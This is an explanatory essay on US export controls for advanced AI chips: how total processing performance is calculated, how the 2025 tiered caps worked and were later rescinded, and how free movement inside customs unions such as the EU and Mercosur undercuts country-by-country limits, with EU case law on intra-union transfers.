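# Coordinating tiered national export controls on advanced chips across a customs union

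## Chips, export licences and customs unions

An export control is a rule that requires sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain goods abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the most powerful artificial intelligence chips, and how many a buyer can get depends partly on the buyer's country. A customs union is a group of countries that charge the same tariffs on goods from outside and let goods move freely among themselves. This free movement makes country-by-country limits hard to enforce. The United States may set one limit for Germany and another for Poland, but goods can move between them without a customs check because both are in the European Union. Mercosur in South America, the Gulf Cooperation Council, and the Eurasian Economic Union, which is centred on Russia, face versions of the same problem, though their customs unions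 vary in completeness.

### Accelerators and the reasons for controlling them

An accelerator is a chip that does a great many small calculations at once. Training an AI model consists mostly of repeatedly multiplying big tables of numbers, which an accelerator does far faster than the general-purpose processor in a laptop. The best-known accelerators come from the American company Nvidia, including the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2022). The H100 is no longer the newest, but IFP, a think tank in Washington, points out that chips of its generation still power some of America's largest AI data centres.

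Advanced chips are dual-use items, meaning they have both civilian uses, such as in a hospital, and military ones, such as in a weapons laboratory. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses such exports, justified its controls on the grounds that China's government was putting vast resources into modernising its armed forces and that advanced chips would improve its ability to process and analyse data. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS stated a wider aim of keeping the technology from hostile governments and non-state groups "in the PRC and elsewhere".

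The United States also wants to sell chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), exports earn money for American companies and draw undecided countries towards American technology, but each shipment puts computing power somewhere the United States does not control. The controls differ by country because the United States weighs these benefits against that risk; if it wanted only secrecy, it would refuse everyone. It acts as a supplier state, one whose law controls the chip wherever it goes, and has at times sorted countries into tiers and capped the computing power that some of them could receive.

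### Total processing performance

To write a limit, a regulator needs a way of measuring chips. The American measure is total processing performance, or TPP. *The Commerce Control List*, the BIS catalogue of controlled items, gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical top speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Chip makers conventionally count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. A chip works faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length puts low-precision and high-precision arithmetic on one scale. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest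 score counts.

Data sheets often list speeds "with sparsity", meaning that the chip skips some of the multiplications in which one number is zero. Only dense calculations, which skip none, count under the control list. On its product page, NVIDIA gives the H100 SXM a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, with an asterisk. The footnote for the asterisk is in an older data sheet from NVIDIA (2024): without sparsity, the figures are half as high. For the A100, NVIDIA prints both speeds, so no halving is necessary.

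| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP (speed × 16) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| H100 NVL | 835.5 | 13,368 |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 |

The H100 therefore scores about 15,800 and the A100 about 5,000. Anyone who overlooks the asterisk gets nearly 31,700 for the H100. The 8-bit figures give the same score, since the H100 runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. At 64 bits it performs only 67 trillion operations per second, for a score of 4,288. The "highest score" rule matters because this is below 4,800, where the main American entry for these chips starts. The A100 exceeds that threshold by 4 per cent.

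A regulator can add up the TPP of all the servers in a data centre, or in a country, and compare the total with a cap. A standard server with eight H100s has a TPP of about 127,000. The total does not account for memory, so a cap in TPP treats the H100 and the H200 as equivalent. According to IFP, the H200 has the same processing die as the H100 but more and better memory, and is better for running finished models.

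### How a licence works, and how far US law reaches

A licence, which EU law calls an authorisation, is official permission for one or more exports. In *What is a reexport?*, a guide for companies outside the United States, BIS tells the exporter to establish what the item is, where it will end up, and who will use it for what. The item's entry in the control list gives the reasons for control, which the exporter compares with the destination country to see whether the export needs a licence. If it does, a licence exception may remove the need, provided the deal meets its conditions. Finally, the exporter checks the user against BIS's lists of people and companies. Exports to anyone listed need a licence even if the earlier steps required none, and even for ordinary goods going to a friendly country.

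If the exporter needs a licence, it applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a policy that depends on the destination. BIS may start from a presumption of approval for close allies and a presumption of denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. For destinations in between, there is room for bargaining. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Emirati company G42 negotiated for months, sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took on Microsoft as a partner before it could buy Nvidia chips.

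US export controls, unlike most countries', still apply after goods have left the country. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the US rules on jurisdiction, they cover every item of US origin "wherever located". Sending such an item from one foreign country to another is a re-export and may need its own US licence. A change of user or use within one foreign country is an "in-country transfer" and may also need a licence. Goods that merely pass through a country are treated as exports to their final destination, so a shipment to Poland that stops in Germany still counts as an export to Poland.

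Nvidia's chips raise a further difficulty, because a contractor in Taiwan fabricates them. A chip made in Taiwan is not obviously American. BIS deals with this through its foreign direct product rule, which brings a foreign-made item under US law if American technology lies far enough behind it. For accelerators there are two ways to meet the test:

- The chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, for example design software.
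- The chip comes from a plant in which some essential piece of equipment, testing machines included, is itself the direct product of such technology or software.

It is hard to make an advanced chip anywhere without meeting one of these. The rule at first applied only to some destinations, but in January 2025 BIS extended it to chips bound for any country, as the law firm Covington explained at the time. The worldwide wording was still in the regulations in April 2026. The rule also covers computers that contain the chips. A server that a European firm assembles from Taiwanese-made accelerators is therefore very likely under US jurisdiction, which allows BIS to require a licence. Whether it does depends on the item, the destination and the user.

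The newest extension concerns remote access, in which a customer uses chips in a distant data centre over a network, without the chips moving. BIS (2026) announced a rule in November to stop companies from getting round the controls in this way. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule's central provision requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country.

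The United States has this reach in law, but enforcing the rules abroad is harder. BIS can fine a foreign company or cut it off from American goods. Its officials may carry out checks abroad, but BIS regulations require them to respect the host country's jurisdiction and, as far as possible, its law. The United States therefore depends a good deal on the exporter, the buyer and the other government to learn where a chip has gone.

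### Customs unions and free circulation

In a free-trade area, each country keeps its own tariffs on outside goods. Members still have to check goods at their internal borders, or importers would bring everything in through the country with the lowest tariff. A customs union removes that reason for checking by giving all its members one common external tariff. Goods from a third country (any country outside the union) go through customs once, at the first member they enter. They are then in free circulation and can move to other members like domestic goods, at least where the union is complete.

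In the EU, the importer files a declaration, pays any duty and tax due, and meets any import rules that apply. Computers and chips generally enter duty-free under the WTO's Information Technology Agreement, so for a server this step is mostly paperwork. Once customs releases the server, it can be traded between member states on the same terms as one built in the EU.

Tariffs set the duty on goods entering a territory, whereas export controls govern which goods leave and who might use them. Governments regard export controls as part of their national security, so countries that merged their tariffs years ago may still want to set these controls alone. The European Community completed its customs union in 1968 but had no common regime for dual-use exports until 1995. Turkey has been in a customs union with the EU for industrial goods since the end of 1995, yet it lies outside the EU's export-control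 law. A German firm that sells a listed dual-use item to a Turkish customer therefore needs an authorisation, as it would for any other third country. Free-circulation status shows that import formalities are complete, but not whether the government that supplied the goods agreed to their onward shipment.

The EU has a common tariff, free circulation and a shared law on dual-use exports, Regulation (EU) 2021/821 (the Dual-Use Regulation), which binds every member directly. Annex I of the regulation lists the items that need an authorisation to leave the EU, and other articles let members control unlisted items in certain cases. Each member's licensing office decides on applications from exporters established there (in Germany this is the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control, or BAFA). The authorisation is valid throughout the union, so a company with a German one may ship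 from Rotterdam. Customs officers check for it when the goods are declared for export. Only a short list of especially sensitive items, in Annex IV, needs an authorisation to move between members, but the sales papers for anything in Annex I must state that the item is subject to control if it leaves the EU.

### A server on the road to Poland

EU law controls exports from the EU. US rules apply country by country, and their definition of a re-export contains no exception for foreign customs unions. BIS does make a similar exception for domestic trade, exempting shipments between the United States and Puerto Rico.

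In January 2025 BIS issued a rule that divided the world into three tiers. Covington's summary lists the 18 places that shared the top tier with the United States. They included Germany but not Poland, which fell into the middle tier, where a cap applied. BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule still illustrates the difficulty, because it put two members of the same customs union in different tiers.

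Suppose a cloud company in Frankfurt had bought a server with eight H100s under that rule, used it there for a few months, and then moved it by lorry to a new data centre in Warsaw. Under EU law, the server had been in free circulation since customs released it on arrival, and it stayed within the union. No officer stopped the lorry, and neither the German nor the Polish licensing office had an application to consider. Under US law, the move was a re-export from a country without a cap to a country with one. A move to Munich would have triggered no further US requirement if the company had kept using the server for the same work, because neither the user nor the use would have changed.

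One server would probably have fallen under the rule's exception for small shipments, which allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. A large data centre holds many times that number.

The difficulty remained after the tiers were removed. The rule of November 2026 brings back an older system of licensing by groups of countries and, according to Morrison Foerster, adds a licence requirement for five more countries because chips might be diverted through them. Brazil is the only Mercosur member among the five. A chip bound for São Paulo now needs a licence because of its destination, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and qualifies for an exclusion. The added requirement does not apply to a chip bound for Montevideo.

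The gap in the records grows with the number of chips moved. If the company in Frankfurt had moved ten thousand H100s to Warsaw without telling anyone, BIS would have kept counting about 158 million TPP in Germany, which had no cap, and would not have counted it toward Poland's cap.

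## Working out which limit applies to each member

No US rule currently caps how many accelerators Poland, Germany or any other EU member may buy. A buyer in Warsaw may still need a US licence, depending on who owns the company and whom its data centre serves. Because these rules change often, an official or exporter should first check which version will be in force when the chips ship.

Limits come in several kinds, and one shipment can fall under more than one of them:

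- A limit by country depends on where the chips will be. It can be a cap, or just a requirement to apply for a licence.
- A limit by company follows the buyer wherever it operates. BIS usually looks past the buyer to its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership.
- A limit by installation depends on how much computing power a data centre, or a group of linked ones, contains or supplies to certain customers.
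- A limit by deal comes out of negotiation with one government or company, as in the Gulf, and its terms may be secret.

The three-tier AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 combined limits by country and by company and left room for negotiated agreements. It is no longer in effect, but it is the most complete design so far, and it shows what a member would have to look up if tiers came back.

### The three tiers of January 2025

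The *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), archived by AGORA, required exporters to have a licence to send the most powerful accelerators anywhere in the world. The next steps depended on the country.

The top tier included ten EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. It also included Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. A buyer with its premises and headquarters in this group could use an exception to the licence requirement, and no cap applied. It had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to anyone outside the group without permission from BIS.

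The Frankfurt company that moved ten thousand H100s to Warsaw would have broken that promise. BIS might not have had a copy of the certificate, because exporters had to submit it only for buyers receiving a total of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

The other 17 EU members were below the top tier. Eleven of them are in central and eastern Europe: Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania, Bulgaria and the three Baltic states (Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania). The remaining six are Portugal, Luxembourg, Austria, Malta, Greece and Cyprus. The European Commission objected to the split at once. These members were in the middle tier with most of the world's countries, and BIS would presume approval for them up to a cap and refuse applications beyond it. BIS would presume denial for the bottom tier, which consisted of Macau and Country Group D:5, the BIS list of countries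 under a US arms embargo, which includes China and Russia. Cyprus needed a separate check against that list because the United States has long had an arms embargo on the island, though it has suspended the embargo in recent years.

The limit depended on where a buyer was headquartered as well as where it was located. A Polish company's subsidiary in Berlin could not use the top-tier exception, because its parent was in Poland. The rules were less clear for a German company building in Warsaw. One clause gave a presumption of approval to any company headquartered in the top tier, while another capped what BIS would license to Poland, and neither clause said which took precedence. The German company would have needed to ask BIS before signing a contract for the chips.

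### The cap on each country

Each middle-tier country could receive 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027. At 15,832 TPP each, that is 49,900 H100s. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* (2025) gives the rounded figure of 50,000. The cap did not depend on the size of a country's economy, so Malta had the same cap as Poland or India.

BIS itself planned to add up the TPP of every licence it granted for a country from 2025 onwards and announce on its website whether the country had reached its cap. Applicants had to state the total TPP of their order and file a separate application for each capped country. They also had to attach a purchase order, so they could not reserve a share of the cap for chips they had not yet agreed to buy. The regulation did not let the Polish government divide Poland's cap among Polish buyers. In practice, the allocation would have gone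 to whoever applied first, so a university that took a year to arrange funding could have found nothing left.

By giving assurances to the United States, a government could raise its country's cap to as much as 1.58 billion TPP, double the standard cap. The regulation included a list for countries that had done this, but it was empty when BIS published the rule. An official applying such a rule therefore has to check whether a country has given assurances, as well as checking the standard cap.

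BIS set the yearly limit on the small-order exception, about 1,700 H100s, for each ultimate parent company, so a company could not multiply it by ordering through several subsidiaries. The exporter had to send BIS a certificate from the buyer and give notice before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. BIS counted only licences towards a country's cap, so these orders would not have counted. Thirty unrelated buyers using the full exception could have brought about 51,000 H100s into Poland in a year, more than the cap allowed in three years.

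Factories could also receive chips without using up the cap. A private company in Czechia that built servers for customers elsewhere could receive accelerators under a manufacturing exception, as long as it tracked how many arrived and left. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept this exception when it removed most of the rule.

### Companies with their own limits

A large operator could avoid the country cap by becoming a validated end user, a company that BIS has vetted in advance and that can receive chips without a licence for each order. The rule had two versions of this status for data centres.

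National status covered one company in one country, and a company that wanted to build in both Poland and Romania had to obtain it twice. It was open to companies from the top and middle tiers. For a company from below the top tier, it depended on an arrangement between that company's government and the United States. Each company then had a cap of its own in each country, which rose every quarter until 2027:

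| Period | Cap per company per country (million TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| Last quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Each figure is the total a company could have installed by then, and none of it counted towards the country's cap. By 2027, one approved company in Poland could have run more than six times the computing power allowed to all the country's unapproved buyers combined.

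Universal status was for companies headquartered in top-tier countries and let them build in most of the world under one approval. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

Suppose an American cloud company owned computing power equal to a million H100s. At least 500,000 had to stay in the United States. Up to 250,000 could go to middle-tier countries, with no more than 70,000 in Poland, which was more than Poland's country cap. A German operator with universal status had to meet the 75 per cent rule but had no separate US minimum. Any computing power it placed in 17 of the other 26 EU members counted towards the remaining 25 per cent. If it put the full 7 per cent in each of Poland, Austria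 and Czechia, it had 4 per cent left for all other countries below the top tier.

### A 100-megawatt data centre in Poland

Developers usually describe a data centre by its electrical power, so an official has to convert megawatts into chips and chips into TPP. NVIDIA rates its eight-H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. If cooling and electrical losses add 20 per cent, each chip needs about 1.53 kilowatts. A site that draws 100 megawatts in total can then run about 65,000 H100s, with a combined TPP of 1.03 billion.

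That is 31 per cent above Poland's cap, even if nobody else in the country had bought anything. The developer would have had these choices:

- Build a smaller site. The cap would have run out at about 76 megawatts.
- Wait for the Polish government to give assurances. With the cap doubled, the site would have used 65 per cent of it.
- Obtain national status. The company's own cap passed 1.03 billion TPP in the third quarter of 2025, when it reached 1.27 billion.
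- Let an operator with universal status own the chips. To stay within 7 per cent, the operator would have needed about 930,000 H100s, or their equivalent, worldwide.

Newer hardware changes the result considerably. NVIDIA's 2026 generation, Rubin, performs about 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second in training, which gives a TPP of 140,000, nearly nine times that of the H100. It also uses more electricity. The table assumes 3.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the site's other electricity use. This is a rough figure that a developer would replace with the supplier's.

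| | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in a 100-megawatt site | 65,000 | 28,600 |
| Total TPP | 1.03 billion | 4.0 billion |
| Share of Poland's cap | 131% | 506% |
| Chips that the cap would allow | 49,900 | 5,600 |
| Size of site that would use up the cap | 76 megawatts | 20 megawatts |

A cap of 790 million TPP therefore covers about 50,000 chips of one generation but fewer than 6,000 two generations later. The total computing power allowed stays the same, because each new chip does more work, but a competitive AI company needs more computing power over those years, and the country cap would not have risen before 2028. Even a doubled cap would not have covered the Rubin site. A company with national status could not have built it until the last quarter of 2026, when its own cap reached 4.27 billion TPP.

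TPP is a chip's highest score across bit lengths, so a Polish weather service running its models at 64 bits would have used up the cap at the same rate as an AI company that needed fast 4-bit arithmetic.

### The end of the rule and the draft of early 2026

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave companies until 15 May, 120 days after publication, to comply with most of it. No country ever hit its cap, because a few days before that deadline BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

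The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which made it hard to tell what the law was. For example, since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country, such as Malaysia. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had merged this requirement into its worldwide one, so when BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it was unclear whether the older one still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that BIS issued guidance in May 2026 confirming that it did, for Chinese companies and their subsidiaries in every country outside the United States. Wise (2026), in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, traced the confusion to the rollback of the Diffusion Rule.

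Meanwhile, the Commerce Department had drafted a replacement. According to press reports in March 2026, the draft tied the depth of the review to the size of the cluster, the group of chips that work together as one machine. Clusters of fewer than about 1,000 chips would have received a light review. For 200,000 chips or more, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances or invest in AI in the United States. The department withdrew the draft that month without publishing it.

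A rule of this kind would have suited a customs union better in one respect, because a cluster in Poland would have faced the same test as one of the same size in Germany. But a buyer could have split a large order into several small clusters in different members, and no one member's authorities would have seen the total. The investment condition would also have favoured members with money to spend, since Estonia could hardly have matched an offer from France.

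### What applies now

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally ended the tiers and caps, along with the worldwide licence requirement, on 19 November 2026. Exporters instead need a licence to send advanced chips to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, three BIS lists of countries of concern, and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

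To find the limit on a particular shipment, an official or exporter can work through these questions:

1. Is the destination in one of the three groups, or is it one of the five countries? If so, the shipment needs a licence unless an exception applies. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five, so it is worth checking again before each shipment.
2. Where are the headquarters of the buyer and of its ultimate parent? If either is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, the sale needs a licence wherever the chips are going.
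3. Is the buyer American, or does it have an American ultimate parent? In the five countries such a buyer is exempt, on condition that the exporter reports the shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the reports are monthly.
4. Will the data centre supply more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies from China or another embargoed country? If so, a licence is necessary under the rule's remote-access provisions.
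5. Has the buyer's government made a deal with the United States, or does an existing licence contain conditions? These may allow more than the published rules do, or less.

A Polish cloud company that buys H100s for its own data centre in Warsaw and has only European customers answers no to all five questions. It needs no licence on any of these grounds and faces no cap. If a Shenzhen company owned it, it would need a licence under the second question. The usual checks on individual users and uses apply in either case.

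The change has moved the dividing lines within customs unions. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) names Armenia, Belarus and Bahrain among the countries in the three groups. The other members of the Eurasian Economic Union and the Gulf Cooperation Council are also in these groups.

| Customs union | Position under the AI Diffusion Rule | Members that need a licence because of the destination since November 2026 |
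|---|---|---|
| European Union | Ten members in the top tier, 17 below it | None, though exporters should check the position of Cyprus |
| Mercosur | All active members in the middle tier | Brazil |
| Gulf Cooperation Council | All members in the middle tier | All six |
| Eurasian Economic Union | Russia and Belarus in the bottom tier, the rest in the middle | All five |

All EU members again face the same limit, but Mercosur members now face different ones. Every member of the Eurasian Economic Union has the same licence requirement, but their chances of approval differ. Russia and Belarus are under a US arms embargo and Armenia is not, so an application for Armenia has a chance of approval, while one for Belarus does not.

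The EU's present position may not last. BIS issued the November rule as an interim final rule, so it is already in force, but BIS may still change it after public comments close on 19 January 2027. BIS also said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". Such a country could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips, or a lower status in the US export control system, and BIS could cut off individual companies there. Because the penalties apply country by country, BIS could put one EU member under a licence requirement and leave the other 26 alone if it decided that member had let chips through to China. That would split the union again.

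### The argument over sorting by country

BIS explained the 2025 tiers in the rule's preamble, excerpted in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It said that advanced AI models could help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance, but that the same models could bring large benefits if run by operators the government had vetted. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added a commercial aim, that "the world’s AI runs on American rails".

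Sorting by country is easier in practice because an exporter can read the destination off an order form, whereas finding out who really owns a newly formed company in Kuala Lumpur may take weeks. Tiers also give governments something to bargain for, since a country that tightens its own controls can hope for a higher cap or a better tier. The Carnegie Endowment favoured revising the tiers over abandoning them.

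John Villasenor opposed the rule in a Brookings Institution commentary, *The New AI Diffusion Export Control Rule Will Undermine US AI Leadership* (2025), arguing that a cap gives a country reason to look for chips that the United States does not control, and that the money it spends on them helps Nvidia's competitors grow. In *The AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) was concerned that partners might drift away from the United States. This can begin well before anyone stops buying American chips. A government that doubts its future supply may sign a research agreement with China, or have its engineers learn Huawei's software, as insurance.

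The effect of a cap depends largely on whether capped countries can buy comparable chips elsewhere. If Chinese chips are scarce or much worse, a capped country has to wait or bargain, and the cap does what BIS intended. If they are good enough and available in quantity, the cap mostly moves customers from one supplier to another. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and American allies before BIS dropped the rule, but these don't show whether capped countries would have switched suppliers. BIS never enforced the caps, so there is no record of how those countries would have responded.

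By the rule's own figures, Poland would not necessarily have been short of computing power, since a single American operator could have installed more there than the country cap allowed. The buyers who stood to lose were Polish companies and universities without approved status, which would have had to share 50,000 H100s or rent from a foreign operator. The critics' point about resentment is therefore stronger than any claim that the rule would have left middle-tier countries short of computing power. Their case would also have grown stronger over time, because the country cap was fixed for three years while company caps rose eightfold, and alternatives to American chips could be expected to improve. A revised system could meet part of this objection by also raising country caps on a schedule.

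Sorting by company instead of country would avoid insulting allies, and the requirement for Chinese-owned buyers already works that way. But it relies on exporters to find out who owns each buyer, and the five-country requirement suggests that BIS does not think this is enough where the risk of diversion is high. The list includes Singapore even though it is a close American partner.

For the EU, the simplest revision would be to put all 27 members in one tier. The United States would then have to give the member with the weakest enforcement the same access to chips as Germany, or restrict Germany as tightly as it restricts that member.

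## What free movement inside the union does to a national cap

A cap on one member of a customs union works only if that member cannot exceed it by buying from its neighbours. No EU member has a cap today, but caps could return under a new tier system. The US licence requirement for Brazil already creates a milder version of the problem in Mercosur.

### A union with two members

A hypothetical customs union has two members, Northland and Southland. Northland has no cap, and its companies want 200,000 accelerators. Southland has a cap of 50,000, and its companies want 100,000. Southland's cap is close to the one that the January 2025 rule set for each middle-tier country.

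Suppose first that chips move freely and nobody asks for a US licence. Southland's companies buy 50,000 chips directly and another 50,000 from dealers in Northland. The supplier state's records show 250,000 chips in Northland and 50,000 in Southland, but the true figures are 200,000 and 100,000. The cap then acts like a small tax. If a chip costs $30,000 and the dealers add 3 per cent, Southland pays an extra $45 million on a bill of $3 billion, or 1.5 per cent. The 50,000 extra sales in Northland would be hard to notice. Davies, in *What impact will the US' new AI chip export restrictions have*, mentions a report that Microsoft alone bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, in 2024.

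The supplier state can instead require a licence for each transfer from Northland to Southland, and refuse further licences once Southland has 50,000 chips. If every company obeys, Southland ends up 50,000 chips short. If the requirement stops only four-fifths of the extra chips, 10,000 still get through. Only companies that obey the rule have to do the paperwork. For example, a firm with offices in both countries has to apply for a licence before it moves its own servers between them.

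A pooled cap covers the whole union with one figure. To set it, the supplier state has to choose a number for Northland, which had no limit before. If it adds the 200,000 chips that Northland wants to Southland's cap of 50,000, the pool is 250,000, but companies in the union want 300,000. Chips can then cross the internal border without breaking any limit, but the two members still have to share a shortage of 50,000. Dividing the pool in proportion to demand gives Southland about 83,300 chips and Northland about 166,700. That is 33,300 fewer than Northland could buy before, so it has good reason to refuse. If Northland insists on its full 200,000, Southland gets only 50,000, as it did under its own cap.

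Putting both members in one tier also makes the internal border irrelevant. If both are in the top tier, each buys what it wants, and the supplier state no longer limits Southland. If both are in the capped tier, each gets 50,000. Southland then has no well-stocked neighbour to buy from, but Northland loses three-quarters of its computing power.

Southland's companies may not need to move any chips. An operator can put the extra 50,000 in a data centre in Northland and sell time on them over the network. Antonia Hmaidi and Wendy Chang of MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, expected this in Europe. In *US swings boldly to block China’s AI progress*, they gave the example of a cloud provider with customers in Austria that builds in Germany, where it needs no permit. This arrangement suits the supplier state well if it is worried that chips will be shipped from Southland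 to China, but if it wants to limit how much computing Southland's companies can do, the cap has failed. Either way, Southland loses the construction work, the tax revenue and legal authority over the machines.

| Arrangement | Chips in Northland | Chips in Southland | Unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free movement, no licence for onward transfers | 200,000 | 100,000 | None |
| Licence for each transfer, everyone obeys | 200,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 in Southland |
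| Licence for each transfer, 80 per cent effective | 200,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 in Southland |
| Pool of 250,000, divided by demand | 166,700 | 83,300 | 33,300 in Northland, 16,700 in Southland |
| Both members in the top tier | 200,000 | 100,000 | None |
| Both members capped at 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 in Northland, 50,000 in Southland |
| Extra data centre in Northland serves Southland | 250,000 | 50,000 | None |

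Free movement makes no difference to Southland's cap if the country wants fewer than the 50,000 chips it is allowed. Hmaidi and Chang thought the 2025 quotas were high enough to have little effect in the short run. That was surely right for Malta, but a single 100-megawatt data center filled with H100s would have put Poland over its cap.

### Moving chips between EU members

The EU treaties forbid members to restrict trade with one another through quotas or measures with the same effect, such as licence requirements. Article 36 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows exceptions on a few grounds, including public security.

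The European Court of Justice clarified how far that exception goes for strategic goods in *Criminal proceedings against Aimé Richardt and Les Accessoires Scientifiques SNC* (1991), a smuggling case. A French company had agreed to supply equipment for making memory circuits to a Soviet purchasing agency. One of the machines was American and had entered free circulation in France. In May 1985 Aeroflot cancelled the flight that was to carry the goods from Paris to Moscow, so Air France sent them by lorry to the airport in Luxembourg. Customs officers there seized the American machine because it had no Luxembourg transit licence.

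The EU's highest court held that Luxembourg could require the licence regardless of the papers France had issued, because public security includes threats from abroad. But a member may restrict trade on this ground only if no milder measure would be enough. The court added that confiscation might go too far if returning the machine to France would have been sufficient.

That machine was bound for Moscow. If a server went from Frankfurt to Warsaw and stayed there, Germany would have to explain how a chip in Poland threatened German security.

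Exports from the EU come under different rules, because trade policy towards third countries belongs to the union as a whole. The European Court of Justice's *Fritz Werner Industrie-Ausrüstungen GmbH v Federal Republic of Germany* (1995) concerned Germany's refusal to license the export of a vacuum furnace to Libya. Germany had introduced the licence requirement to keep such equipment out of Libya's missile programme. The Court ruled that an export control is part of the common commercial policy even when its purpose is security. Otherwise each member could decide what counted as trade policy, and differences between their export rules would disturb trade inside the union. A member may therefore restrict exports only where EU law authorises it. The Court upheld the German requirement because the 1969 export regulation contained a public-security exception.

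The European Court of Justice took the same approach in a criminal case it decided the same day, *Criminal proceedings against Peter Leifer, Reinhold Otto Krauskopf and Otto Holzer* (1995). It also accepted that a licensing office may require an exporter to prove that the goods are for civilian use.

The main authority for national licensing is now the Dual-Use Regulation. Its Article 11 deals with movement between members. Accelerators are not in Annex IV, the short list of items that always need an authorisation for this. *Annex IV List referred to in Article 22(1) of this Regulation* (2017), from the previous regulation, shows what kind of goods it covers: stealth technology, chemical-weapons items and nuclear items, among others. For all other dual-use items, a member can require an authorisation for a transfer to another member only when three conditions hold together:

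- The company or the licensing office knows that the final destination is outside the EU.
- Exporting the item there directly would need an authorisation, and no general or global one covers it.
- Nobody will process the item in the member it goes to first.

Under Article 11, BAFA, the German licensing office, could control a server that it knows will go from Frankfurt to Warsaw and then on to Minsk, but not one that will stay in Warsaw. A member therefore cannot use Article 11 to enforce an American cap on another member. The article also rules out checks at internal borders, so even the permitted controls depend on company records and ordinary inspections.

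Thirteen members, including Germany and the Netherlands, have taken up the power, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's note on *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Another 13, including France, Italy and Poland, have not. In Belgium only Flanders has the power, and had not used it by May 2026. A server going from Paris to Minsk through Warsaw would need no French transfer licence, so the first official check would come when someone declared it for export from the EU.

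Finland's national control on powerful chips does not restrict movement within the union either. The Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Act on the Export Control of Dual-Use Items* (2024) applies the control only to destinations outside the EU's customs territory, so a company can still move accelerators from Helsinki to Tallinn without Finnish authorisation.

### Obeying a US condition and enforcing one

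A European company can probably keep a promise to the United States not to move chips to another member state. The rules on free movement bind governments, so a company may leave its own servers in Frankfurt for any reason. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws, but it lists only American measures against Cuba and Iran, not the chip controls. The Commission can, however, extend the list.

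Competition law is the bigger risk. If a chip supplier forbids its German distributors to sell to customers in Poland, it is dividing the single market, and EU law normally treats that as a serious restriction of competition. The supplier could argue that US law left it no choice, but it is not settled how far that defence works when the law is foreign, and it would not work at all for a ban that went further than US law required. A contract clause that forbids transfers without any required US licence is therefore safer than one that forbids sales to Poland, and it stays correct when the rules change.

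Enforcement by a member is much harder. Finnish law comes closest to allowing it. When the Finnish foreign ministry decides on an authorisation, the Act requires it to consider restrictions on re-export and whether Finland is keeping to the conditions on which it can obtain controlled foreign goods. The ministry can therefore take a promise to BIS into account when a company applies to export American chips to India. But the company does not apply when it moves the chips to Poland for its own use, so the ministry has no decision in which to consider the promise.

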